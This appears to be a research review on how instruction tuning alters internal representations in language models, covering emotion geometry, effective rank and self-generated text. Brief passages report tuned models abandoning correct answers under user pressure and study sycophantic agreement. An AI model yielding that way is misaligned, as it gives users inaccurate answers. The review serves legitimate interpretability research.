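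A fairer test would use text that a base model can easily continue, such as "The larger of 12 and 7 is 12. The larger of 47 and 83 is", and compare the probabilities the model assigns to 47 and 83. If base Llama stayed at chance on several such prompts, a lack of ability would be the more likely explanation.

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) made this kind of test possible for emotions by giving base and tuned models the same prompt, with two solved examples of naming the emotion in a text. Keeman then copied the activation just before the answer from the run on one text into the run on another. In base Gemma 2 9B, this shifted the prediction towards the first text's emotion in up to 87.5 percent of cases when the texts contained emotion words, and up to 62.5 percent when they did not. With eight emotions, chance was 12.5 percent. A base model can therefore be suitable for showing that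 a representation affects an answer, if the prompt lets it do the task.

An intervention proves little if the base model does no better than chance on the prompt. If a model always answers A, removing its number direction won't lower its accuracy below 50 percent, whether or not it uses that direction elsewhere. Researchers who want to show that a model uses a representation should first find a prompt on which the base model does better than chance. If they can't, they can test the tuned model, but then the result applies only to the tuned model.

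Clear geometry at a layer doesn't show that the model uses the representation there, either. In tuned Llama, Cacioli added a direction for numerical size at several layers while the model compared quantities. At layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was fairly weak, this changed the answer probabilities about four times as much as adding random directions, though by only 2.8 percentage points on average. The effect was just 1.2 times that of random directions at layer 23, where the pattern was strongest.

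The result at layer 23 may partly reflect how Cacioli found the direction. The method fitted 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where many different directions fit perfectly, so the model may use a different one. Or the model may by then have passed the information to the position where it writes its answer, so changing it at the number is too late to affect the answer.

Tuned models can also have orderly geometry for a task they fail. Tuned Llama and Mistral represented durations and distances logarithmically but were at chance when comparing them. The questions mixed units, such as a year and 200 days, so the models may have failed at converting units. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this situation but did not run it.

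### Silhouette scores for emotions

For emotions, Keeman measured how tightly texts about the same emotion cluster in the model's activations, using the silhouette score. For each item, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The item's score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the silhouette is the average over all items. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups, around 0 for overlapping groups, and negative if items are typically closer to another group than to their own.

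The silhouette score depends on how the researcher groups the texts. Suppose a text about grief that contains emotion words has the activation (0, 0), and one without emotion words has (0, 3). The corresponding texts about rage are at (1, 0) and (1, 3). If we group them by emotion, each text is at distance 3 from its partner and an average of 2.08 from the other group, which gives a silhouette of −0.31. If we group them by whether they contain emotion words, those distances are 1 and 3.08, and the silhouette rises to 0.68 because the activations cluster by wording rather than by emotion.

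Keeman made the same comparison with 80 texts that contain emotion words and 96 that convey an emotion only through the situation, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn nearby.

| Matched pair | By emotion, base | By emotion, tuned | By wording, base | By wording, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.042 | 0.040 | 0.108 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.117 | 0.066 |
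| Gemma 2 9B | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.072 | 0.133 |

In Llama 3 8B, instruction tuning doubled the silhouette score for emotion, raising it above the score for wording. Gemma 2 9B changed in the opposite direction, and the smallest pair hardly changed. Keeman suggests that tuning reorganises how Llama represents emotions, whereas Gemma already acquires a similar organisation in pretraining.

The choice of layer could also explain this pattern. Keeman took other geometric measurements at the layer where a simple classifier best identified the emotions in the texts with emotion words. If the silhouettes also come from layers chosen this way, they compare layer 18 of base Llama 3 8B with layer 32 of the tuned version, and layer 33 of base Gemma with layer 22 of the tuned version. The higher score would then come from the later layer in both pairs. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best layers were 12 and 11,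 and the silhouettes were almost identical. The classifiers were nearly perfect at their best layers, so tiny differences in accuracy could have decided which layer ranked best.

Layer 32 is also the last layer of Llama 3 8B, and Keeman recorded the activations just before the model names the emotion. Clusters at that point may reflect the word the model is about to write more than how it understood the text.

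Even the higher silhouette scores are below 0.1, and Keeman reports no margins of error for them. Keeman labels the geometric analysis exploratory. A separate test measured whether texts about one emotion cluster together across different topics. None of its 48 results remained significant after correction for multiple testing, though there were too few texts to detect effects of the size Keeman observed. Keeman wrote all 96 texts without emotion words, and no independent readers checked which emotions they convey.

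The classifier results are more consistent. Without emotion words, the classifiers distinguished the eight emotions with an AUROC of at least 0.93 in all six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The base model scored slightly higher than its tuned version in every pair. Information about emotions therefore remains after tuning, even if its arrangement changes.

### Emotions in six small matched pairs

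A second study, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026), found much less change in the arrangement. It used short passages describing people experiencing 21 emotions, including a neutral state. For each emotion, Jeong averaged the activations at the end of the passages and subtracted the average over all 21. Jeong then used RSA to compare the base and tuned versions over all 210 pairs of emotions, at the layer where these vectors differed most from one another.

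| Matched pair | Layer, base | Layer, tuned | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 13 | 13 | 0.985 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 15 | 15 | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 12 | 0.950 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 13 | 11 | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 11 | 0.918 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 9 | 15 | 0.190 |

The first five correlations are high, but it isn't clear how much real change they leave room for. Tuned Llama 3.2 3B was as similar to the larger tuned Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.919, as to its own base model. Jeong doesn't report how closely a single model's results match across different sets of passages. If tables made from two halves of the passages correlated at only 0.92 for the same model, the changes in Llama 3.2 3B and SmolLM2 could be entirely noise.

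Jeong explains the Gemma 3 1B result by proposing that tuning reorganises emotions only when the base model has not organised them well. But the base model's activations were so similar to one another that the measurement may have failed. Unrelated neutral sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, and the base model's emotion table had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.25 with those of the other models. A table that is mostly noise will correlate poorly with any other, regardless of what tuning did. Jeong acknowledges this problem and that one model is too few to support the explanation.

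The number format is another concern. Jeong ran the models in float16, which cannot store values above 65,504, and base Gemma 3 1B produced invalid values from about layer 12. The comparison used layer 9, which was still stable, but Jeong can't rule out an effect of the format there. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, also got invalid values from Gemma 2 27B in float16 and switched to bfloat16, which can store much larger values. Keeman's Gemma results also come from float16. The near-perfect classifiers suggest that those activations were intact, but the silhouette measurements are still worth repeating in bfloat16.

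Similar emotion geometry doesn't imply similar behaviour. Under repeated pressure from the user, tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B gave up a correct answer in eight of ten scenarios and tuned Llama 3.2 3B in two, yet their emotion tables correlated at 0.81. Emotion geometry may have little to do with this behaviour, so one pair of models cannot show that representations and behaviour are separate in general.

### Whether the emotion results conflict

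The two studies share no matched pair. The closest pairs are Keeman's Llama 3 8B and Jeong's Llama 3.1 8B, which are different releases. The studies' Gemma models differ in generation and size. Jeong compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 12, while Keeman's silhouette scores probably come from much later layers, with a different layer for each version.

The metrics also measure different things. RSA on averaged emotion vectors is unaffected by how widely individual texts scatter around the average, but the silhouette depends on it. For example, suppose two texts about grief are at −1 and 1 on a line, and two about rage are at 3 and 5. Their silhouette is 0.47. If tuning moves the grief texts to −0.5 and 0.5 and the rage texts to 3.5 and 4.5, the silhouette rises to 0.75, but comparing the group averages would show no change, because they are still 0 and 4.

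How researchers extract the vectors can matter even more. Jeong's table from passages correlated at only 0.09 with a table from text the model generated in tuned Mistral 7B, and at 0.36 in tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Switching the generation method from float16 to an 8-bit format gave correlations of 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama. Changing details such as the number of samples, the token position and the layer lowered the correlation to 0.02 or 0.03. Jeong describes the settings for some of these runs inconsistently, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general finding that extraction choices matter.

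Measuring the same tuned model with two different procedures can thus produce geometries that differ much more than those of the tuned model and its base model measured with one procedure. If one paper reports a base model's geometry and another reports a tuned model's, it is therefore unsafe to attribute the difference to tuning.

The results therefore don't establish a real conflict. To test for one, a researcher could run base and tuned Llama 3 8B on Keeman's texts and compute RSA and the silhouettes at every layer. If the silhouettes differed at matching layers while RSA stayed high, tuning would have changed how tightly texts cluster without rearranging the emotions. If they agreed, the doubling would come from the choice of layer.

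So far, tuning often appears to preserve the average arrangement of emotions, but the changes in clustering that Keeman reports need further study. The evidence is limited because the number and emotion studies are all single-author preprints from 2026, and most of the models have 9 billion parameters or fewer.

### Anthropic's emotion geometry in a base model

Hollowell's September 2026 study tests whether a much larger set of emotions has the same arrangement in a base model. It repeats work by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, who used short stories written by Claude to compute vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a tuned model. Hollowell had the same model write 205,200 new stories to the same design, then ran them through base Gemma 2 27B. Each emotion's vector is the average activation for that emotion minus the overall average.

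Both studies looked for the directions along which the 171 emotion vectors vary most. The main direction separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and the next separated intense emotions such as outrage from quiet ones such as serenity. Human ratings were available for 45 of the emotions.

| Measurement | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Base Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the pleasantness direction | about 27% | 26.7% |
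| Variance along the intensity direction | about 14% | 13.4% |
| Correlation with human ratings of pleasantness | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human ratings of intensity | 0.66 | 0.67 |

With 45 emotions, sampling error could produce a gap in pleasantness this large. The intensity result appeared only in later layers and disappeared when Hollowell repeated the analysis with just the 45 rated emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

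The emotions also formed similar groups in both models, including groups for joy, anger and fear. Hollowell grouped Gemma's emotions 50 times from different random starting points and measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. Gemma's groupings matched Claude's almost as closely as they matched each other, with average scores of 0.66 and 0.69.

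Some of this structure is present before Gemma's first layer. Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma's token embeddings and found a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of pleasantness, but only 0.18 with ratings of intensity. Much of the arrangement may therefore come from word meanings, which would help explain why it appears in such different models.

The replication is good evidence that a model can acquire this broad arrangement without assistant training. It can't measure what tuning changes, because Gemma and Claude also differ in developer and model family. Running the same analysis on tuned Gemma 2 27B with the same stories would provide a matched comparison, and Hollowell has released the code and data needed.

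### Emotion vectors as fixed probes

Even if tuning preserves the arrangement of emotion representations, it could change how active each one is. To measure this, a researcher can run a base model and its tuned version on the same text and score both sets of activations along the same emotion vectors. Using the same vectors puts the scores on one scale, but assumes that each vector represents the same emotion in both models.

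Suppose the direction for calm is (1, 0) in the base model and (0.8, 0.6) in the tuned one, and a text activates calm with strength 5 in both. The activations are (5, 0) and (4, 3). Scoring both with the base model's vector gives 5 and 4, so calm appears to have fallen by 20 percent, though only its direction has changed. If tuning instead added (1, 0) to every activation, the calm score would rise by 1 on every text, including emotionally neutral ones such as train timetables.

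RSA cannot rule out either error, because the distances between activations stay the same if they all rotate together or shift by the same amount. Fixed vectors could therefore still give misleading scores in Llama 3.1 8B, despite the correlation of 0.95.

Computing separate vectors for each model avoids relying on a direction that has changed between them, but the two sets of scores may be on different scales. A better approach is to compute both sets of vectors, measure the cosine similarity between corresponding vectors, and score both models with each set. Subtracting each model's average score on neutral text would remove a uniform shift. An increase in an emotion's activity is more likely to be real if it appears with both sets of vectors.

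Such checks are worthwhile because researchers can't predict from high similarity between emotion tables whether an emotion vector will transfer well, like the truth direction in Llama-3.1-8B, or poorly, like the refusal direction.

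## How post-training changes effective dimension

A researcher can also compare two models without choosing any concept, by measuring how many dimensions their activations spread over. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tracked this number through pretraining and three stages of post-training. Two stages raised it and the third lowered it.

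### Effective rank and the decay exponent

Suppose a researcher collects one activation from each of $M$ texts, subtracts the mean and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $F$. The covariance matrix is

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1M F^\top F$$

Its eigenvectors are the axes along which the activations vary, and its eigenvalues $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the variances along those axes. This list of variances is the covariance spectrum. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance on axis $i$, the effective rank, or RankMe, is

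$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Effective dimension, as measured by RankMe, is 1 if a single axis carries all the variance and equals the number of axes if they all carry the same amount. In language models, the variances roughly follow a power law, $\sigma_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$. Li and colleagues call the exponent αReQ. A larger exponent means a steeper spectrum and usually a lower RankMe.

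Some researchers use the participation ratio instead, $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, which gives more weight to the largest variances. The table compares the measures on two invented spectra with four axes each.

| Variances | Shares of the total | αReQ | RankMe | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 6, 4, 3 | 48%, 24%, 16%, 12% | 1 | 3.46 | 3.05 |
| 144, 36, 16, 9 | 70%, 18%, 8%, 4% | 2 | 2.43 | 1.88 |

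All four axes carry some variance in both cases, so the ordinary rank is 4. The effective rank drops by about one because the second spectrum has more of its variance on the first axis.

Like RSA and SVCCA scores, all three numbers would stay the same if post-training rotated every activation together.

The variance along a direction is also a poor guide to how much a model's accuracy depends on it. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from OLMo-2 7B, its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 97.0 to 96.6 percent. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 15.5 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A change in effective rank can therefore come mostly from directions that matter little for a given task.

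### Three phases of pretraining

Li and colleagues used saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 12 billion). They ran each checkpoint on 15,000 passages of web text from FineWeb and recorded the last layer's activation at each passage's final token.

Effective rank first collapsed while the learning rate was still increasing and the models produced repetitive text. It then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of short phrases in the training data. Finally, it shrank again, when the Pythia models made most of their gains on factual questions. Intermediate layers went through the same phases. In a simplified model, Li and colleagues reproduced the sequence only under two conditions that also hold in real language models: some tokens were much more common than others, and the representation had fewer dimensions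 than the vocabulary had tokens.

The effective rank of OLMo-2 7B's representations expanded and contracted again late in pretraining. Two base models can therefore differ in effective rank simply because their developers stopped training at different points.

### Supervised, preference and reinforcement stages

Li and colleagues studied one post-training pipeline, Tülu 3.1, which starts from the base model Llama-3.1-8B. It applies supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. They reran the first two stages with the published settings to get intermediate checkpoints from each.

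| Stage | What the model learns from | RankMe | αReQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example replies | Rises | Falls |
| DPO | Pairs of better and worse replies | Rises | Falls |
| RLVR | Automatic checks of its own answers | Falls | Rises |

RankMe moved steadily in one direction within each stage. Li and colleagues describe the direction of these changes but not their size, and they give a different explanation for each stage.

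Li and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning expands the representation because the model memorises individual examples. To investigate, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from different points in its pretraining on about 161,000 assistant dialogues from Anthropic. Starting from a later checkpoint gave a lower loss on held-out Anthropic dialogues but a higher loss on AlpacaFarm, another instruction dataset. They also fine-tuned the checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had a language model compare the two versions' answers to general instructions. The version trained on Anthropic's data won 14 percent of comparisons when fine-tuned from an early checkpoint and 9 percent from a later one. The later checkpoints also had a higher RankMe, a measure of effective rank, which Li and colleagues connect with greater sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data. But longer pretraining changes much else in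 a model besides its effective rank, and the experiment doesn't test the expansion that fine-tuning itself produces.

The explanation for DPO comes from the form of its loss. Let $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ measure how much more probable training has made the preferred and the rejected reply, relative to a fixed reference model. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)=-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_w}}{e^{\hat r_w}+e^{\hat r_l}}$$

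where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The right-hand side is a contrastive loss, the kind that trains image models to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Contrastive training is known to increase effective dimension in image models, so an increase under DPO is unsurprising, though this is an argument by analogy.

To study how varied the model's solutions were under RLVR, Li and colleagues used pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct, on competition mathematics problems. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model scored higher than its DPO starting point at $k=16$ but lower at $k=256$.

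For example, suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its average pass@16 is 28 percent and its average pass@256 is 99 percent. If training raises the chance to 50 percent on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@16 rises to 50 percent and average pass@256 falls to 50 percent, because the model solves the first problem more reliably but can no longer solve the second.

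Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search more widely. They acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation, because reinforcement learning lowered both the effective rank and the variety of solutions. Compressing the activations without further training could show whether a lower effective rank reduces that variety.

Every stage processed the same web passages, so differences between stages come from the weights rather than the text. However, the results cover only web pages and a single pipeline, and effective rank on conversations could change differently.

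### Eight matched pairs near the prediction

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of eight models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It divides each activation into parts according to the token the model was about to predict.

The method scales the unembedding vector of the most probable next token to length 1 and removes the activation's component along it. If the activation is (2, 2, 1) and the prediction direction is (1, 0, 0), the remainder is (0, 2, 1). Guda then finds the few axes along which these remainders vary most across all prompts. These axes form a subspace called D, the next few form a second subspace, S, and the rest, called F, covers more than 99 percent of the dimensions. The participation ratio determines how many axes D and S contain.

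Guda describes D and S as close to the prediction, although both are at right angles to the prediction direction by construction. Guda still found that when ten tuned models continued short story openings, scrambling D changed the first new token in 64 percent of cases and scrambling S changed it in 28 percent.

It is less clear that the prediction direction has much effect on D. In the tuned models, that direction is at about 84 degrees to the main axes of variation and accounts for little of the variance between prompts. Removing it should therefore barely change those axes, so D is probably close to what an ordinary analysis of the main axes would find. Guda acknowledges not testing a random direction, or the second most likely token's direction, in its place.

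Guda compared base and tuned models on 224 prompts, made by wording each of 14 simple questions in 16 ways. In one, the model must answer in one word whether 2 + 2 equals 4. The table gives participation ratios averaged over five depths.

| Matched pair | D, base | D, tuned | F, base | F, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.6 | 4.7 | 54.7 | 44.0 |
| Llama 8B | 2.9 | 4.0 | 47.2 | 40.0 |
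| Gemma 9B | 3.6 | 4.7 | 38.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 5.3 | 3.7 | 53.8 | 45.7 |
| Gemma 27B | 5.4 | 3.8 | 60.2 | 33.0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 7.2 | 5.0 | 63.8 | 61.1 |
| Llama 70B | 5.0 | 4.0 | 54.8 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 72B | 4.9 | 4.3 | 64.1 | 42.5 |

Every model has a narrow D and a much broader F, both before and after tuning. Guda concludes that tuning sharpens this organisation rather than creating it.

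The evidence that tuning also compresses D is weaker. The effective dimension of D fell in five pairs but rose in the three smallest models, and Guda's summary describes no systematic shift. The number of axes that D keeps is stronger evidence of compression, since it fell in seven of the eight pairs.

F changed more consistently, with its effective dimension falling in all eight pairs, from an average of 54.6 to 42.0. Part of this fall could come from how the method divides axes between D and F. If D keeps fewer axes, more of the high-variance ones can end up in F, which makes F's spectrum steeper and lowers its participation ratio. But this can't explain the largest fall, in Gemma 27B, because that was the only pair in which D kept more axes after tuning.

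Tuning had a clearer effect on how the prompts are arranged in D. Guda compared how similar prompts are when they ask the same question and when they ask different ones. In D, the gap between the two averages was 0.47 to 1.35 standard deviations in base models and 1.55 to 1.91 in their tuned versions. D also became less sensitive to paraphrase in the models where paraphrasing had mattered most. One would expect this of models trained to follow instructions, because the prompts are themselves instructions.

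### Differences in text, layer and metric

Guda's results look like the opposite of the expansion that Li and colleagues found in supervised and preference training, but the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues used the whole activation at the last layer, on thousands of unrelated web passages, while Guda used parts of the activation, averaged over several depths, on small variations of 14 questions.

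The choice of text alone could explain the difference. A tuned model that is insensitive to a question's wording will place the question's 16 versions close together, which removes some of the variation among Guda's prompts. Unrelated web passages are not rewordings of one another, so the same model could spread them over more dimensions than its base model does. Text can also have a larger effect than tuning. In the ten tuned models, D had an average effective dimension of 4.0 on the questions and 13.6 on story openings.

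The metrics can also disagree on the same data, with one showing an expansion and the other a slight contraction. Suppose a base model spreads its variance equally over four axes, so that both RankMe and the participation ratio are 4. If the tuned model puts half of the variance on one axis and 1 percent on each of fifty others, RankMe rises to 14.1 but the participation ratio falls to 3.9.

The Tülu checkpoints could be used to compare the results directly, by running the base model and the model from each stage on both sets of texts and computing both metrics on the whole activation at every layer. If the effective dimension rose on web text and fell on the questions, the choice of text would explain the apparent conflict.

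### Stages hidden by the label "tuned"

Training stages can have opposite effects that cancel out when a researcher compares only the base model and the final release. If effective rank rises from 100 to 130 during supervised and preference training and falls back to 100 during reinforcement learning, the comparison shows no change. A difference between two developers' tuned models could also come from how much of each kind of training they used. Guda's eight tuned models are final releases, so their results can't be attributed to any one stage.

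The stages also appear to differ in which directions they change, which effective rank can't detect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied this for two unwanted behaviours, getting stuck in repetition and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour they selected the feed-forward units that best predicted it and found the small subspace that captured most of those units' variation. They then compared subspaces before and after training with the overlap

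$$S=\frac1r\,\|U_a^\top U_b\|_F^2$$

where the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two subspaces, and $r$ is their number. The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. In three dimensions, the plane of the first two axes and the plane of the first and third have an overlap of 0.5, although both have dimension 2.

Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite the subspace behind a behaviour, while reward-based training largely keeps it and changes how often or how strongly the model uses it. The work on hybrid reasoning models similarly found that imitation teaches new steps and reinforcement learning teaches when to use old ones. A base model's directions may therefore be a better guide to a model trained only by reinforcement learning than to one trained on example replies.

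Studies should therefore state which training stage their model comes from, and include intermediate checkpoints where developers have released them. Even then, the order of the stages matters. In the Tülu pipeline, RLVR came after two stages that had expanded the representation, so the contraction during RLVR may partly undo their effect. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning but without imitation, could help test this. If its effective rank were also lower than its base model's, the contraction would not depend on an earlier expansion.

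## Text the model reads and text it writes

Li and colleagues ran every Tülu checkpoint on web pages, which none of the checkpoints had written. In a conversation, a tuned model also processes text it wrote. *From Simulation to Enaction*, by Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey, tests whether this changes how the tuned model compares with the base model.

Researchers recorded activations from the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-70B in three conditions. In the first, the base model read C4, a collection of English web text. In the second, the tuned model read the same text. In the third, the tuned model processed replies it had written itself, in chat format.

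The distinction between text a model reads and text it writes is about who wrote the text. A transformer's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so running a model over the original prompt followed by its own saved reply gives the same activations as when it wrote the reply, apart from rounding.

### Curves for entropy and surprise

G. and Lindsey tracked eight properties, all of which concern how predictable the text is. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and surprise measures how unlikely the token that actually appeared was:

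$$H=-\sum_v p_v\ln p_v,\qquad S=-\ln p_{\text{actual}}$$

If a model gives one token a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, the entropy, $H$, is 0.33 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the less likely token appears, its surprise, $S$, is 2.30 nats, so the excess surprise, $S-H$, is 1.98 nats. The other properties include entropy and surprise at neighbouring positions and running averages of both.

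For each property, the experimenters sorted the activations by the property's value, divided them into bins and averaged each bin to get its centroid. In all three conditions, the centroids traced an ordered curve through activation space as the value rose.

### Rotation without a change of shape

Suppose the base model's centroids for low, medium and high entropy are at (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0). On the tuned model's own text, they are at (0, 0, −1, 1), (0, 0, 0, −2) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The distances within each set are the same, so the two curves have the same shape. But the cosine between each centroid and its counterpart is 0. The first coordinate rises from −1 to 1 with entropy in the base model but is always 0 on the tuned model's text, so a probe that reads this coordinate could not distinguish the entropy levels there.

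Procrustes similarity measures whether two curves have the same shape by rotating one to fit the other. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the matched centroids of two sets. Subtract each set's mean and scale each set so that its squared entries add up to 1. A common version of the measure is then

$$\max_{Q^\top Q=I}\ \sum_i (Qa_i)^\top b_i$$

where $Q$ can be any rotation or reflection. In the example, swapping the first two axes with the last two makes the curves coincide, so the similarity is 1. It would also be 1 if every centroid had moved to the opposite side of the origin, which would make the cosines −1.

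*From Simulation to Enaction* uses Procrustes similarity only to compare layers within each condition. In the base model, the curves keep roughly the same shape from about layer 10 to layer 60. On the tuned model's own text, the shape changes sharply around layer 20. To compare the models with each other, the experimenters used linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), another measure that rotation does not affect:

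$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|A^\top B\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F}$$

The rows of $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of centroids with their means subtracted, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

### Results for Llama-3.1-70B

The table compares the tuned model's curves at layer 21, out of 80, with those of the base model on web text.

| Text in the tuned model | Average cosine of matched centroids | CKA |
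|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven properties, 0.07 for the eighth | 0.19 for the same exception, with no other low values |
| Its own replies | −0.06 to −0.38 for all eight | At least 0.79 for six properties, 0.16 and 0.23 for the others |

The exception on web text is the entropy of the prediction made just before the current token appeared. The curve for this entropy also changed shape on the model's own replies, as did the curve for the surprise of the previous token.

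G. and Lindsey conclude that tuning leaves the representation of outside text close to the base model's, while generation rotates it into new directions. "Close" overstates the similarity for a cosine of 0.33, an angle of 71 degrees. The negative cosines correspond to angles between 93 and 112 degrees, so most of these curves are nearer to a right angle than to a reversal.

The claim about shape is less well supported. The paper's main text reports CKA values of only 0.2 to 0.5 for the same comparison and calls the shapes partially preserved, without explaining why the layer 21 values are so much higher. Two ordered curves can also easily have a high CKA even when their spacing differs. If four centroids lie on a line at −3, −1, 1 and 3 in one model and at −4, −1, 2 and 3 in the other, the gaps between them change from 2, 2 and 2 to 3, 3 and 1, but CKA is still 0.96.

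### Template, authorship and entropy

In the first row of the table, only the weights differ. In the second, the kind of text, the chat template and the author also differ, and the base model never processed the replies. Any of these differences could therefore have caused the rotation.

To isolate the effect of authorship, G. and Lindsey kept the tuned model and the chat format but replaced the assistant's turns with ones written by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The curves for the two kinds of reply were nearly as far from parallel as in the original comparison, though the paper gives no cosines for this control. They infer that authorship matters most and the template much less.

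This inference also requires comparing the curves for Qwen's replies with those for web text, which the tuned Llama hadn't written either. If authorship is the cause, the two sets should line up. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, all three sets of curves could be at right angles to one another. Each kind of text would then have its own directions, and self-written text would not be special. The replacement replies also came from a model with less than a twentieth of Llama's parameters, so they probably differed in quality as well as authorship.

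The control also doesn't hold entropy constant. The tuned model's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text, and entropy was below 1 nat for nearly all tokens in its own replies. The experimenters describe matching centroids by their value in nats. Because the two ranges differ so much, this matching could produce negative cosines even if nothing had rotated.

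Suppose both models represent entropy in the same way, as a position on a line equal to its value. The web-text bins are at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 nats, with a mean of 2. The bins for the model's own text are at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.2. The two sets share only the value 0.5. After subtracting each set's mean, the centroid for that value is at −1.5 for web text and 0.3 for the model's own text, so the cosine between them is −1. If the base and tuned models both read web text, their entropy ranges would be similar and this problem would hardly arise.

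Matching the bins by rank would avoid the false reversal, but it would pair a typical web token at 1.74 nats with a typical reply token at 0.02. If the curve bends, its low end may run in a different direction from the rest, and the cosine would again be low even if authorship had no effect.

The result for excess surprise is some evidence against this explanation. Excess surprise should average close to zero both on text that a model samples from its own probabilities and on web text read by a well-calibrated base model, yet its cosine was also negative. Lower entropy may therefore explain only part of the rotation. The experimenters could test this by selecting tokens so that both kinds of text have the same distribution of entropy and recomputing the curves.

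### Evidence that the tuned model reacts to its own text

The entropy measurements are stronger evidence than the curves that authorship matters. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other tuned models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all the replies. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own replies. If Llama's replies were simply easier to predict, the other four models should have had their lowest entropy on Llama's replies too.

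The base Llama showed almost no such preference, but it was reading the tuned model's replies, not its own. A test on OLMo-3 32B avoided this problem by having each checkpoint process text that it had generated itself. The base checkpoint had no advantage on its own text. After supervised fine-tuning, an advantage appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Preference training extended the advantage to the user's turn and to text without a template, and reinforcement learning increased it.

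G. and Lindsey also tested how one token affects the uncertainty about the next. They appended tokens of varying surprise to a fixed context and compared the entropy before, $H$, with the entropy after, $H'$:

$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar in all conditions. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text in both models but strongly negative for the tuned model in a chat. For example, with an invented slope of 0.2, a starting entropy of 1 nat and a surprise of 2 nats, the entropy rises to 1.2 nats if $\beta$ is zero and falls to 0.8 if $\beta$ is −0.4. But all the chat measurements came from the first token of a reply, which often determines how the sentence continues, and this could account for part of the drop.

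Steering the tuned model's activations towards the centroids for high surprise raised its output entropy. But steering them along the entropy curve from the model's own replies, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed output entropy by only about 0.04 nats in chats. A researcher can read entropy off that curve, but the model's later layers seem to make little use of it.

A model's own text can also be out of place when it follows a different prompt. The experimenters took the opening "Haggis is" from the tuned model's answer to a question about haggis and placed it after a request to think of any food. The rest of the reply then had higher entropy than when the same opening followed the haggis question. This happened in all eight subject areas they tried, while the base model showed the reverse. Saved replies therefore fairly represent a model's own behaviour only when they follow their original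 prompts.

### Tests by other researchers

No independent group appears to have repeated the rotation measurement, but related experiments help to narrow down its possible causes.

In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, a follow-up study, G. (2026) asked the same tuned Llama whether it had written various short texts. It gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for texts by people. It also gave a low probability for famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, though it predicts them with very low entropy, so low entropy alone doesn't determine its answer. Summaries by the base model received about the same probability as its own, so the answer may depend on whether a text resembles what it would write.

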